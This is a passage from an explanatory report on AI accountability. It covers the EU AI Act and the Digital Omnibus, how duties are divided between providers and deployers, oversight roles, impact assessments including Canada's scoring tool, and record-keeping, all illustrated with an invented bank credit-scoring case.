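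The United States has no general federal law comparable to the AI Act, and federal policy has discouraged states from passing their own. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But older laws still apply. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. If the applicant asks in time, the lender has 30 days to reply. The applicant can sue a lender that breaks this law.

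A US law from the 1970s that does not mention AI gives refused borrowers a clearer right to reasons today than the AI Act gives borrowers in the EU. Anyone looking for existing obligations should search the rules for the activity, such as lending or hiring, as well as the rules for AI.

### The dispute over the Digital Omnibus

The European Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The release presented the changes as a way to help companies while keeping the law's main provisions. Critics on opposite sides disputed this.

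In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo considers the Digital Omnibus "more cosmetic than real" because it only gives the EU more time, and a requirement that is excessive in 2026 will still be excessive in 2027.

For listed uses, Raposo is largely right that the law only changed the timing. The technical requirements for a credit-scoring system, for example, are nearly the same as before. Supporters can reply that the law also moved machinery largely out of the Act and into its own safety law, and let small and mid-sized companies use simpler documentation, but few of these changes affect credit scoring. They can also reply that more time could solve the problem of missing standards. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on the standards bodies, which had published one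 standard by October 2026 and have until December 2027 to finish the rest.

Civil society groups objected that the EU was weakening protection. Some, including the campaign network European Digital Rights, called the wider package of digital reforms a rollback of fundamental rights. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities supported simplification but opposed the Commission's plan to end public registration for listed systems that providers consider low-risk. Without registration, outsiders would have struggled to find out which companies had exempted themselves.

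The legislators can answer that they kept registration and added two prohibitions. They also set fixed start dates for the high-risk duties, whereas the Commission had proposed linking the start to the availability of standards. These are real concessions, but the one on registration is incomplete. Providers still have to register exempted systems, but they no longer have to publish a summary of why they consider them exempt. They must keep that assessment ready for the authorities, but journalists and applicants cannot read it.

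The transitional rule gives the rights groups a better argument than the delay alone. The original Act already exempted older systems, but the Digital Omnibus gave providers another 16 months to sell listed systems that will be exempt. If a customer's bank uses one of these systems, the duties may still not apply to it in December 2027. Legislators could have postponed the duties and still required every system in use to meet them by a later date, as they did for public authorities.

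## Assigning duties to people and companies

The AI Act assigns each duty to a type of company, which must then assign it to its own staff. Either step can give the duty to a company or person unable to fulfil it. In the loan case, the bank must assign someone to oversee the credit scores, but it could choose a loan officer who cannot see the data behind a score or approve a loan that the system has rejected.

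### Provider, deployer and model maker

The Act assigns duties roughly according to what each party controls. The software firm, as provider, is accountable for how the scoring system works, and the bank, as deployer, for how its staff use it.

Human oversight depends on both companies. Article 14 requires the firm to design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it. Article 26 requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Constantino (2025) argues in *Accountable AI* that the two articles only work together, but notes that some readers apply Article 14 to developers alone. A stop button is useless if the bank lets nobody press it, and a well-trained loan officer cannot help a customer if the software automatically issues a refusal letter for every low score.

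A third company may be involved if the firm builds on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that, under the Act, such a model becomes part of an AI system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. If the firm uses a language model to read applicants' payslips, Article 53 requires the model's maker to document the model and tell the firm enough about its abilities and limits for the firm to meet its own duties. That article gives the maker no duties to the refused customer. The firm is responsible for the whole scoring system, including the part that reads payslips.

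The division is less clear if the firm trains the language model further on its own payslips. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that below this threshold, the original maker apparently remains responsible for a model that another company has changed. The documentation may then describe a model with different biases from the one in use. This gap matters less in the loan case than it would for a simple chatbot, because the firm must test and document its high-risk system anyway.

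### When the bank becomes the provider

A deployer can take on a provider's duties without intending to. Under Article 25, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, this can happen when a company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of a system that isn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

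A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Retraining therefore counts as a substantial modification only in some cases.

| What the bank does | Provider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the minimum score, as the instructions allow | Software firm | The system itself has not changed |
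| Retrains the model on newer repayment records, within limits the firm has assessed | Software firm | The firm planned for the change |
| Adds applicants' shopping histories to the model, which affects its compliance | Bank | Substantial modification |
| Uses the credit score to screen job applicants | Bank | New intended purpose |
| Sells the system to other lenders under its own name | Bank | New name on the product |

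The firm and the bank can avoid a dispute about retraining by agreeing on limits in advance. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard for providers, describes how to document planned changes. The provider specifies the data, the test methods and the numerical limits for an acceptable result, and considers the combined effect of successive changes. The firm might allow the bank to retrain the loan model every three months as long as accuracy falls by no more than one percentage point (an invented limit). If the bank went beyond the limit, it would have to stop or be ready to defend the change as its own.

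If the bank becomes the provider, the software firm is no longer the provider of that system, but it must still help the bank. The Digital Omnibus now specifies that, where relevant, this help includes documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and technical access for testing. A seller is exempt from this duty if it has clearly said that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. The exemption suits a company that sells general office software, but the bank's software firm can hardly use it for a credit-scoring system, which was high-risk from the start.

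The bank would then have to carry out its own conformity assessment and write its own technical documentation. It would also need a quality management system, but under Article 17(4), a financial institution that follows EU rules on internal governance has already met most of that requirement. Only the parts on risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting still apply.

### What a contract can shift

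A purchase contract may settle less of this than companies often assume. Article 25's rule on names and trademarks applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently, so a bank selling the system under its own name could agree that the firm will keep doing the conformity assessment. The rules on modification and changed purpose contain no such wording. Even for a new name, it is uncertain whether an authority must accept the companies' arrangement or whether the contract only decides which of them pays the other. The bank would be wise to assume that the authority will approach it, because its name is on the product.

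Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written contract with its suppliers that sets out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but makers of general-purpose models are not. The rule covers the contract between the software firm and the maker of its payslip reader, but not the bank's purchase from the firm, so the bank has to negotiate its own terms.

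To answer for its decisions, the bank should have a contract that requires the firm to give notice before it updates the model, explain an individual score quickly enough for the bank to meet its own deadline, and help investigate complaints. An indemnity, which obliges the firm to cover the bank's losses, is also useful, but it only provides money. Article 86 places the duty to explain a decision on the deployer, here the bank, and the customer is not a party to the contract. A clause making the firm "responsible for all explanations" would therefore leave the bank with the same duty and possibly without the information to fulfil it.

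### From the company to a named role

The AI Act works inside a company mainly through the provider's quality management system. Article 17 lets the provider decide what the system's "accountability framework" contains, so the harmonised standard EN 18286 is very important.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, EN 18286 took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Official Journal cited it. Since then, providers that follow it have been presumed to comply.

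The accountability framework in the October 2025 draft, whose wording may differ from the final text, requires top management to give someone the authority both to ensure that the quality management system meets the standard and to report on its performance. The company must also make someone responsible for monitoring and addressing each legal requirement, and define decision-making authority for every AI system. The most useful requirement is that the company make a specific role accountable for overseeing risk management and approving risk controls.

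An inspector can check that last duty by asking who holds the role and looking at what they approved. But the clause does not require that person to be independent, so the software firm could give the role to the product manager whose bonus depends on the release date. The draft also makes a channel for staff to raise concerns optional, although the text describes in detail how a good one should work, with anonymity and protection from reprisals.

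The Digital Omnibus makes the effort required under Article 17 proportionate to the provider's size but keeps the same level of protection. A firm with 12 employees could therefore assign several roles to one person, as long as its system still meets the requirements.

How these standards are written has drawn criticism. In a November notice, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to act on the transparency of the organisations that write them. This matters directly for accountability because the standards largely determine what an authority will accept as adequate.

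ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers similar topics for any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI, and outside auditors can certify an organisation against it. It would suit the bank, whereas EN 18286 is for providers. The draft of EN 18286 adapts several clauses from ISO/IEC 42001, including those on leadership and objectives. However, an organisation largely sets its own objectives for AI under ISO/IEC 42001, while the European draft defines quality as compliance with the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 certification is reasonable evidence that a company has organised its management of AI, but it gives no presumption that a product meets the Act.

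The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models goes further in separating roles. Its Commitment 8 applies to companies that have signed up to the code's safety chapter and make models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the four responsibilities that these companies must assign:

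- Oversight: supervising how the company manages risk, normally through a committee of the board.
- Ownership: managing the risks, which falls to executives who run research or products.
- Support and monitoring: helping the owners and checking on them, under an executive who does not run the risky business.
- Assurance: telling the board whether the arrangements work, usually through internal audit.

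Companies must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Many companies besides the largest AI developers should do the same, because giving a manager a job title costs nothing but achieves little if the manager has no budget or data.

### A responsibility table for the loan case

A responsibility table is a simple way to find duties that nobody has been assigned. The version below uses invented job titles. It separates the person who decides from those who do the work, and makes someone else responsible for checking.

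| Task | Who decides | Who does the work | Who checks | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a new version of the model | Firm's head of product | Firm's engineers | Firm's compliance manager | Firm's compliance manager |
| Setting the minimum score | Bank's head of lending | Credit analysts | Bank's risk department | Bank's chief risk officer |
| Retraining the model at the bank | Bank's head of lending, within the firm's limits | Bank's data team | Bank's risk department, using the firm's tests | Bank's chief risk officer |
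| Refusing an application | Loan officer | Loan officer, using the score | Senior lender, on a sample | Loan officer, for that application |
| Answering a refused customer | Complaints manager | Complaints staff, with information from the firm | Bank's compliance department | Complaints manager, who can reopen the application |
| Suspending the system after a fault | Bank's chief risk officer | Bank's IT staff | Internal audit, afterwards | Bank's chief risk officer or a deputy on call |

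The last column is usually the hardest to fill in. A bank may have a committee that can recommend suspending a system, an IT department that can switch it off and a lending department that will object to the lost business, but it may not have decided who has the final say. The bank also needs a way to process loans while the system is off. Without one, the chief risk officer will find it hard to use the power to stop the system.

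The table also shows where the bank relies on another company. The bank's complaints manager cannot explain a score without information from that company, so the purchase contract must require the company to supply what the manager needs to carry out the row on answering customers. Each row also needs a deputy to cover absences, such as when the complaints manager is on holiday.

### The moral crumple zone

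A complete table of duties can still assign a duty to the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the result a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

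One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing information. They made serious errors. Elish argues that years of reliance on automation had also left pilots less practised at flying by hand, and that blaming the crew hides this.

A less dramatic example comes from lending. Suppose a loan officer handles 80 applications in an eight-hour day, or one every six minutes. The officer can accept the AI system's refusal with one click, but needs a written justification and a manager's signature to override it. The officer sees the applicant's score but not the employment history behind it. If a wrongly refused customer complains, the bank can say a qualified human made the final decision.

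Several signs of this problem are visible before anything goes wrong. The named person learns about changes to the system only after they happen, has never used their power to stop it, or must explain every decision to disagree with the software but none to agree with it. A very low override rate is another warning sign, although an accurate system would also produce one. The bank could tell the difference by putting 20 test applications with obvious errors in the officers' queue. Catching only three would show that the officers' sign-off provides little oversight.

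More training would help only partly. *AI Governance for Safe Rural Automation* (Lawal, Koppel and Putans, 2026) cites research showing that people who supervise automated systems may trust them too much, reject them without good reason or struggle to judge when to step in. The Digital Omnibus also weakened the AI Act's general duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now need only take measures to support that understanding. For high-risk systems, Article 26 still requires the people overseeing them to have competence and authority, so a bank that gives its loan officers six minutes and no data would have trouble showing that it complies.

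A company can also make the opposite mistake and assign responsibility to nobody. Constantino describes Robodebt, a system the Australian government introduced in 2016 to find overpaid social security benefits. It compared benefit records with annual income and issued a debt unless the recipient could prove it wrong. A federal court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. According to Constantino, the government had relied on the calculations without having a person check their accuracy. Having an overworked clerk sign off on each debt would have created a crumple zone instead. The scheme needed someone senior enough to halt it when the method turned out to be wrong.

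### An executive, a board or separate lines of control

Companies mostly choose between three structures for overseeing AI, and often combine them. A named executive is the easiest for outsiders to hold to account. Under UK financial regulation, for example, senior managers at banks have written responsibilities, and regulators can penalise them personally. In 2023 the regulator fined a former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, £81,620 for failing to ensure that it managed its suppliers properly during a disastrous computer migration. A bank executive who could face such a fine has a strong reason to ask software suppliers difficult questions. But one person may have conflicting goals, such as increasing lending and reducing unfair refusals.

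An ethics board brings in people with other views, possibly including representatives of the people affected. It is most useful for questions the company's own experts cannot settle, such as whether a lender should use shopping histories at all. But boards usually only advise, and management can ignore them. In 2022 most members of the ethics board at Axon, a US company that makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones against their advice. Axon then paused the project, so the board had some influence, but only because its members resigned publicly.

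With separate lines of control, the people who run a system manage its risks, an independent department checks their work, and internal auditors check both. Banks already work this way, and Commitment 8 follows much the same pattern. This arrangement deals best with the conflict of interest that a single executive faces. It also costs more, and a 12-person software firm could not staff it. Staff in each line may also assume that another line has looked at a problem.

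Little evidence directly compares how well the three structures prevent harm. Separate lines under a named executive seem best for the bank, because most of the departments already exist and the customer's case needs someone at the top who can order a change. The software firm would do better with one responsible executive and an outside reviewer. An ethics board is worth adding at either company if management commits to publishing its reasons whenever it rejects the board's advice.

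### AI agents that work across companies

All of these arrangements assume that a company knows roughly what its system will do, which is harder with AI agents. Suppose the bank's agent is collecting an applicant's documents. It requests an employment history from a payroll company's agent, receives an outdated record, and passes it to the scoring system. The bank refuses the loan. Four companies have a part in the decision (the bank, the payroll company, the software firm and the maker of the model behind the bank's agent), but nobody at any of them chose to request or send that record.

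AI agents add to the familiar "problem of many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to an outcome. Agents choose their own steps, so a responsibility table written in advance may not list the task that goes wrong. They also act faster than people can review, so a human approver is likely to be blamed for failures they had little control over.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises companies to limit in advance what an agent can do and which tools and data it can use. Companies should divide responsibility among their own teams and outside suppliers of models and tools, and require human approval at important points, such as before an agent makes a payment or deletes data. They should also check that these approvals still work, since people who approve hundreds of requests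 can stop reading them. The framework mostly keeps the usual division of responsibility but sets tighter limits on agents. It works well for agents within one company but depends on cooperation between companies when their agents interact.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* takes a more radical approach by examining how agents themselves could take part in accountability. An agent would give accounts of its actions to other agents, demand accounts from them and use the results to improve. In the loan case, the bank's agent could ask the payroll agent how old the record was, reject an unsatisfactory answer and request a newer record. Both agents would need to know in advance which information to keep for such questions.

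The paper also suggests that a rational agent would put more effort into goals for which it might face sanctions, and that one agent could send another a better plan after a failure. This is a research agenda, and the paper only sketches solutions. The suggestion about sanctions is the least convincing part, because an agent responds to a penalty only if its designers have made it do so.

The main objection to making software answerable is that it lets people avoid responsibility. Constantino warns that treating AI systems as fully autonomous could help developers and deployers shift responsibility to machines, which have no legal personality. The payroll company might say that its agent had already explained the error and received a lower reliability rating, but the customer would still have no loan and nobody to question.

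The two positions are compatible if people can use agents' accounts of their actions as evidence. A record of what the bank's agent asked and what the payroll agent replied would make it much easier to find out which company was at fault. The bank would remain accountable to the customer, and the payroll company to the bank. This works only if every agent has an identifiable operator, and the volunteer in the OpenClaw incident could not find out who the agent's operator was.

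### How often companies assign these duties

*Responsible AI in practice* (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2026), the largest survey of what companies disclose about AI, suggests that many companies have put AI on a board's agenda but far fewer can say who is responsible for its effects. It presents the first results of the AI Company Data Initiative, which examined 2,972 companies in 11 sectors.

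| What companies report | Share |
|---|---|
| Oversight of AI by a board or committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| Ability to trace ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| A policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| An AI ethics committee | 3.8% |

Among the companies with a governance team or resource, 11 per cent named their data protection officer as that resource. Giving the job to this officer is a sensible start for a small company, but the officer needs a wider remit and extra training, since a credit score can be unfair without breaching privacy. Of companies worth at least $50 billion, 16.4 per cent had independent resources for AI ethics, compared with 6 per cent of the smallest companies.

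The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* assessed 200 technology companies and found that 77 had published ethical principles for AI, but only 24 explained how they governed AI internally. Nine companies published principles for the first time in 2025, down from 19 the year before.

Both studies measure what companies disclose, which can be more or less than what they do. For the AI Company Data Initiative, a language model searched public documents and recorded an answer only where the evidence was explicit, so a company that never mentions its oversight policy looks the same as one without a policy. A company may also report a board committee that rarely discusses AI. Analysts checked at least 10 per cent of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their results. The sample favours large companies, so the average business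 probably discloses less.

In the survey by Lawal and colleagues, 86.9 per cent of employees said their organisation had implemented human oversight, about seven times the share of companies with a published policy in the larger study. Some of the gap could be due to companies practising oversight without publicising it. But the survey had only 127 valid responses, from people recruited through professional networks and personal contacts, and people may describe their own workplace generously. Neither method shows whether the person in charge can act. A supervisor could find out by asking a bank who can suspend its scoring system and when that person last practised doing it.

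## Assessing impacts and keeping records

If that supervisor later investigates a refused loan, it will have to rely on what the bank and the software firm wrote down at the time, because people's memories will be weak evidence. Before the bank starts using the scoring system, it writes an impact assessment that records the harms it expects and its plans for dealing with them. Technical documentation records how the firm built the system, and logs record what happened to each application.

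### Who owes a fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. According to the official text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 27*, this duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain financial companies. The law firm Freshfields explains that these financial companies are those that evaluate creditworthiness or establish credit scores, and those that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

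The bank is covered even though it is private, because a credit score can determine whether someone gets a home or a phone contract. Most private companies have no such duty. An employer that uses AI to screen job applicants, for example, is using a high-risk system but does not have to carry out an assessment unless it provides a public service. The software firm does not have to carry one out either, because Article 27 applies only to deployers.

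The bank must describe six things:

- the lending process in which it will use the score
- how long and how often it will use the system
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to those groups, in light of what the firm has told the bank about the system
- how its staff will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including its internal governance and complaint mechanisms

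The fourth item requires the most judgement and has the least guidance. Article 27 sets no scale for likelihood or severity, and no level of risk at which the bank must give up its plan. The bank could write that people with short employment histories may receive lower scores without estimating how many people this affects or how much lower their scores are.

The duty applies to the first use of a system, and in similar cases the bank can rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider has already made. The bank must update the information if it "considers" that any of the six items has changed, so the bank decides when an update is needed. Suppose it raises its minimum score from 580 to 600 and refuses a fifth more applicants as a result. The risk has clearly changed, but the bank may never update the assessment if the lending department sees the new minimum as an ordinary business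 decision. A list of changes that always require an update would prevent this, and it should include changes to the minimum score.

Once the assessment is complete, the bank must send the results to the market surveillance authority, which in this case is its financial supervisor. It does not need the supervisor's approval to start using the system and does not have to show the assessment to its customers.

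Deployers must comply from 2 December 2027, using a template that is still a draft. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, invites comments until 15 January 2027 and asks deployers to test the draft on their own systems. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) contributed to the draft. FRA had called for clear and consistent guidance on these assessments in a report based on interviews with AI developers, vendors and users (summarised in Riehle, 2026, *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems*). ENNHRI (2025), a network of national human rights institutions, had asked for meaningful public consultation while the template was being developed. The Commission has met part of that request, although the public saw the questions only after officials had drafted them.

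The bank will probably already have a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data. The Digital Omnibus lets it refer to the relevant parts of that document or copy them into the new one. However, a data protection assessment may not cover the effects of a higher minimum score. The Commission's online copy of Article 27 still has the earlier wording on this point, so the amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, is the safer source.

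### HUDERIA and ISO/IEC 42005

HUDERIA, a method for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, helps with questions that Article 27 leaves open. The Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted it in November 2024. It accompanies the organisation's AI treaty, but states that join the treaty do not have to use it.

HUDERIA has four parts. Assessors analyse the context to decide how thorough the assessment should be, and they identify and consult the people the system may affect. They then rate each possible harm by its gravity, the number of people affected, how hard it would be to reverse, and its probability. Finally, they plan how to avoid the harm, reduce it, restore people to their earlier position or compensate them. Considering reversibility helps a lender distinguish between refusing a car loan, which the customer may get elsewhere the following week, and refusing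 a mortgage, after which the customer may lose the house to another buyer.

Consultation is the clearest difference from the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate, so a bank that consults nobody still complies. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, argues for a lean model that combines expert evaluation with participation by the people whose rights are at stake, and warns against leaving the method to standards bodies that are poorly suited to dealing with fundamental rights.

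ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in May 2025, is strongest on how to organise impact assessments. It advises companies on when to assess a system, who should do the work and approve it, which uses are sensitive enough to need closer attention, and when to repeat the assessment. It covers benefits and foreseeable misuse as well as harms. The standard contains guidance, not requirements, so a company cannot be certified against it.

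The bank will have to use the Commission's template, but it could follow HUDERIA's approach to rating harms and consulting applicants, and use ISO/IEC 42005 to set the timetable and decide who signs. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, from ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is a more specific option for public authorities and divides the work into five phases.

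### How Canada turns answers into duties

Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, to decide which safeguards an automated decision system needs. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete the assessment and publish the results before using a system. They must then apply the safeguards for the system's impact level and review the assessment on a schedule. They must also review it when the system's functions or scope change, a trigger that depends less on the opinion of the organisation using the system than the one in Article 27 does.

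The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its version of 28 May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions give a raw score of up to 169 points: 55 for data, 52 for impact, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, 10 for consultation and 67 for measures such as audit trails, data quality checks and ways to challenge a decision.

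If the mitigation score is at least 80 per cent of its maximum, the department deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. It then expresses the result as a percentage of 169, which gives one of four levels:

- Level I: 0 to 25 per cent, little or no impact
- Level II: 26 to 50 per cent, moderate impact
- Level III: 51 to 75 per cent, high impact
- Level IV: 76 to 100 per cent, very high impact

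Suppose a department builds a system to sort applications to a public loan programme, and the system's raw score is 48. The table shows the result before and after the department improves a few mitigation answers. All the scores are invented.

| | First version | After a few more mitigation answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 48 | 48 |
| Mitigation score | 59 of 77 (76.6%) | 62 of 77 (80.5%) |
| Deduction | 0 | 48 × 0.15 = 7.2 |
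| Current score | 48 | 40.8 |
| Share of 169 | 28.4% | 24.1% |
| Level | II | I |
| Duty to get a peer review | Yes | No |

Three more mitigation points remove the duty to have outside experts review the system. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, that duty applies at Levels II, III and IV. Some other duties also start above Level I. The government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a real Level I system, which helps manage employment insurance claims, list no requirement for peer review, notice to the people affected, or analysis of effects on different groups. That system's mitigation score of 29 was far below the 80 per cent mark, but its raw score of 30 was low enough for Level I without the deduction.

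The deduction sensibly gives departments a reason to add safeguards, and a Level I system must still meet baseline requirements such as legal consultation, testing, monitoring and ways to challenge decisions. But the department answers the mitigation questions itself, and in the example its answers remove the requirement for peer review. A peer reviewer would be well placed to notice if those answers were too generous. A simple correction would be to allow the deduction only after a peer review.

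The deduction also changes the level over a wider range of scores for riskier systems. If every whole-number score is possible, it moves a system from Level II to Level I for raw scores from 44 to 49, from Level III to Level II for scores from 87 to 99, and from Level IV to Level III for scores from 129 to 149. The result for a few scores on either side of each range depends on how the tool rounds percentages.

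Another weakness of the tool is its instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when a department does not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but it has the opposite effect for risk questions. A department that knows little about its training data gets a lower risk score than one that has found a problem.

Some methods don't produce a total score. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) advises EU-funded researchers on how to assess their projects, though it is not official EU guidance. Assessors rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, without numeric scores or averages across rights, as *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports. A serious risk of discrimination therefore stays visible even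 if the privacy risk is low, unlike with the averaged A to G grades. However, someone must still decide what to do about the ratings, whereas Canada's number leads directly to a set of duties.

### The technical file and the logs

Under Article 11 of the AI Act, the provider must write the technical documentation before it sells a high-risk system, and keep it up to date. The file must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and give authorities enough information to check. For the scoring system, the file includes its purpose, its design choices, the origin of the repayment records, the test results, the known limits on accuracy, the human oversight measures and the changes the firm has made since.

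The file must also contain a plan for monitoring the system after sale. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for this plan, which would leave firms three months before the duties begin. Any outside body that assesses the product must accept the simplified documentation that the Digital Omnibus allows smaller companies to use.

The documentation describes the system in general, so an investigator also needs logs, the automatic records of what the system did on particular occasions. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer during use. The article lists minimum contents, such as the period of each use and the identity of the people who verified the results, only for certain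 biometric systems. The firm therefore has to decide what a credit-scoring log should contain.

In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues that records are useful for accountability only if they connect what a system did to the purpose of investigating it. They should show how and why people built the system as they did, as well as how it operates mechanically. By this argument, "log everything" is a poor instruction, because different investigations need different records. When a bank uses a system to assess applications, for example, an engineer looking for a fault needs error messages, while a supervisor looking for discrimination needs the results of thousands of applications in a comparable format. A refused customer needs to know what the bank believed about them when it refused them.

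Article 12 does not include that last purpose. The three it lists all concern the system's safety and monitoring. The firm could therefore record enough to detect a fall in accuracy but too little for the bank to explain a particular refusal. The bank should require in the purchase contract that the logs allow it to reconstruct individual decisions.

### Reconstructing a refusal a year later

Suppose the bank refuses the customer's application on 14 March 2028, and the customer asks about it in March 2029. To answer, the bank would need at least the information below (all values are invented).

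| What the log holds | Entry | Why the bank needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 4.2 | The firm may have retrained the model several times since |
| Inputs | Employment: 7 months; missed payments: 0; income: €2,900 a month; source and date of each item | The customer's current file may contain corrected data |
| Score | 588 | It shows what the system told the loan officer |
| Threshold | 600, in force since 1 March 2028 | The same score would have passed in February, when the minimum was 580 |
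| Human action | Officer 17 opened the application at 10:42 and confirmed the refusal at 10:43, with no comment | It shows how much review took place |

With these entries, the bank can rerun version 4.2 on the stored inputs and check whether the score is still 588. If the score is different, the log is missing something that affected it. Otherwise, the bank can change one input at a time. Suppose the customer had worked for seven years, not seven months, and correcting this raises the score to 641. The bank then knows that the wrong employment history caused the refusal, which the customer would have found very hard to prove.

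This works only if the firm has kept version 4.2 itself, not just its version number. It must also have kept a copy of the inputs the system received, because a link to the customer's file would show the data as it stands in 2029, when the error might no longer be there.

The last two rows may not be in the AI system's log. The bank sets the threshold and records the officer's decision in its own lending software, so the evidence is likely to be split between two companies' products. A shared application number would let the bank match the two sets of records. The times also matter, because a one-minute review with no comment suggests that the officer simply accepted the score.

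Some of these records could be deleted before they are needed. Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market. For logs, Articles 19 and 26 set a minimum of only six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep their logs as part of the documentation that financial services law requires, so the bank may have to keep its logs longer. The software firm is not a financial institution, so it could delete the logs it controls in September 2028, six months before the customer asks. The Digital Omnibus did not change these periods.

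The GDPR limits how long a company can hold personal data, so the bank cannot keep everything indefinitely. It needs a retention period it can justify, and a good starting point is the time customers have to complain or sue. For comparison, US lenders must generally keep consumer credit applications for 25 months after telling the applicant the decision. The bank's contract should bind the firm to the same period the bank chooses.

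### What the documents contain in practice

Few, if any, Article 27 assessments exist yet, so the evidence on quality comes from similar documents. *Testing the applicability of a governance checklist* (2025) examined AI policies at Italian universities, which may have to carry out such assessments if they use AI to grade students. The researchers searched the websites of 100 universities and found policies at 13. Four researchers then scored these policies, and one university that had none, on a 27-item checklist based on the HLEG's seven requirements. They scored each item from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (documented measures that a reader could verify).

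On a scale from 0 to 100, social and environmental well-being averaged 52, accountability 27, fairness 23 and technical robustness 20. The universities wrote more about their ambitions than about procedures. Twelve of the 13 with a policy had not set out a way to appeal against an assessment decision influenced by AI. These universities would have little to write under the sixth item in Article 27, which covers complaint mechanisms.

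These are general policies, not impact assessments, and some universities may have appeal procedures in their ordinary exam rules. The researchers also measured what universities had published, which may differ from what they actually do. Early adopters may well have better documents than the other 87.

The researchers who scored the documents agreed well on whether a measure was absent or fully documented, but only moderately on the two intermediate grades. After discussion they changed 164 of 378 scores, nearly all by a single point. The two coders with technical and educational backgrounds agreed most (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the governance specialist and one of the technical coders agreed least (0.44). A supervisor could therefore check fairly reliably whether a bank has a complaints procedure, but would need people from several disciplines to judge whether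 a vague description of one is adequate.

Canada has the longer record of published assessments. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM*, participants called for better assessments that are easier to find, a public register of systems and stronger oversight. These are opinions from a consultation, so they do not show how many assessments are poor. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the officials in charge call the tool a work in progress and have revised its scoring over time, so two departments' levels may not be comparable if they used different versions.

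### Who decides what counts as an impact

Even a complete and honest assessment can miss the harm that matters most to the people affected. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue that people construct impacts by choosing what to measure, rather than simply finding them, and that these impacts serve as proxies for the harms others experience. If the organisation under assessment chooses the measures, it helps set the standard by which others will judge it.

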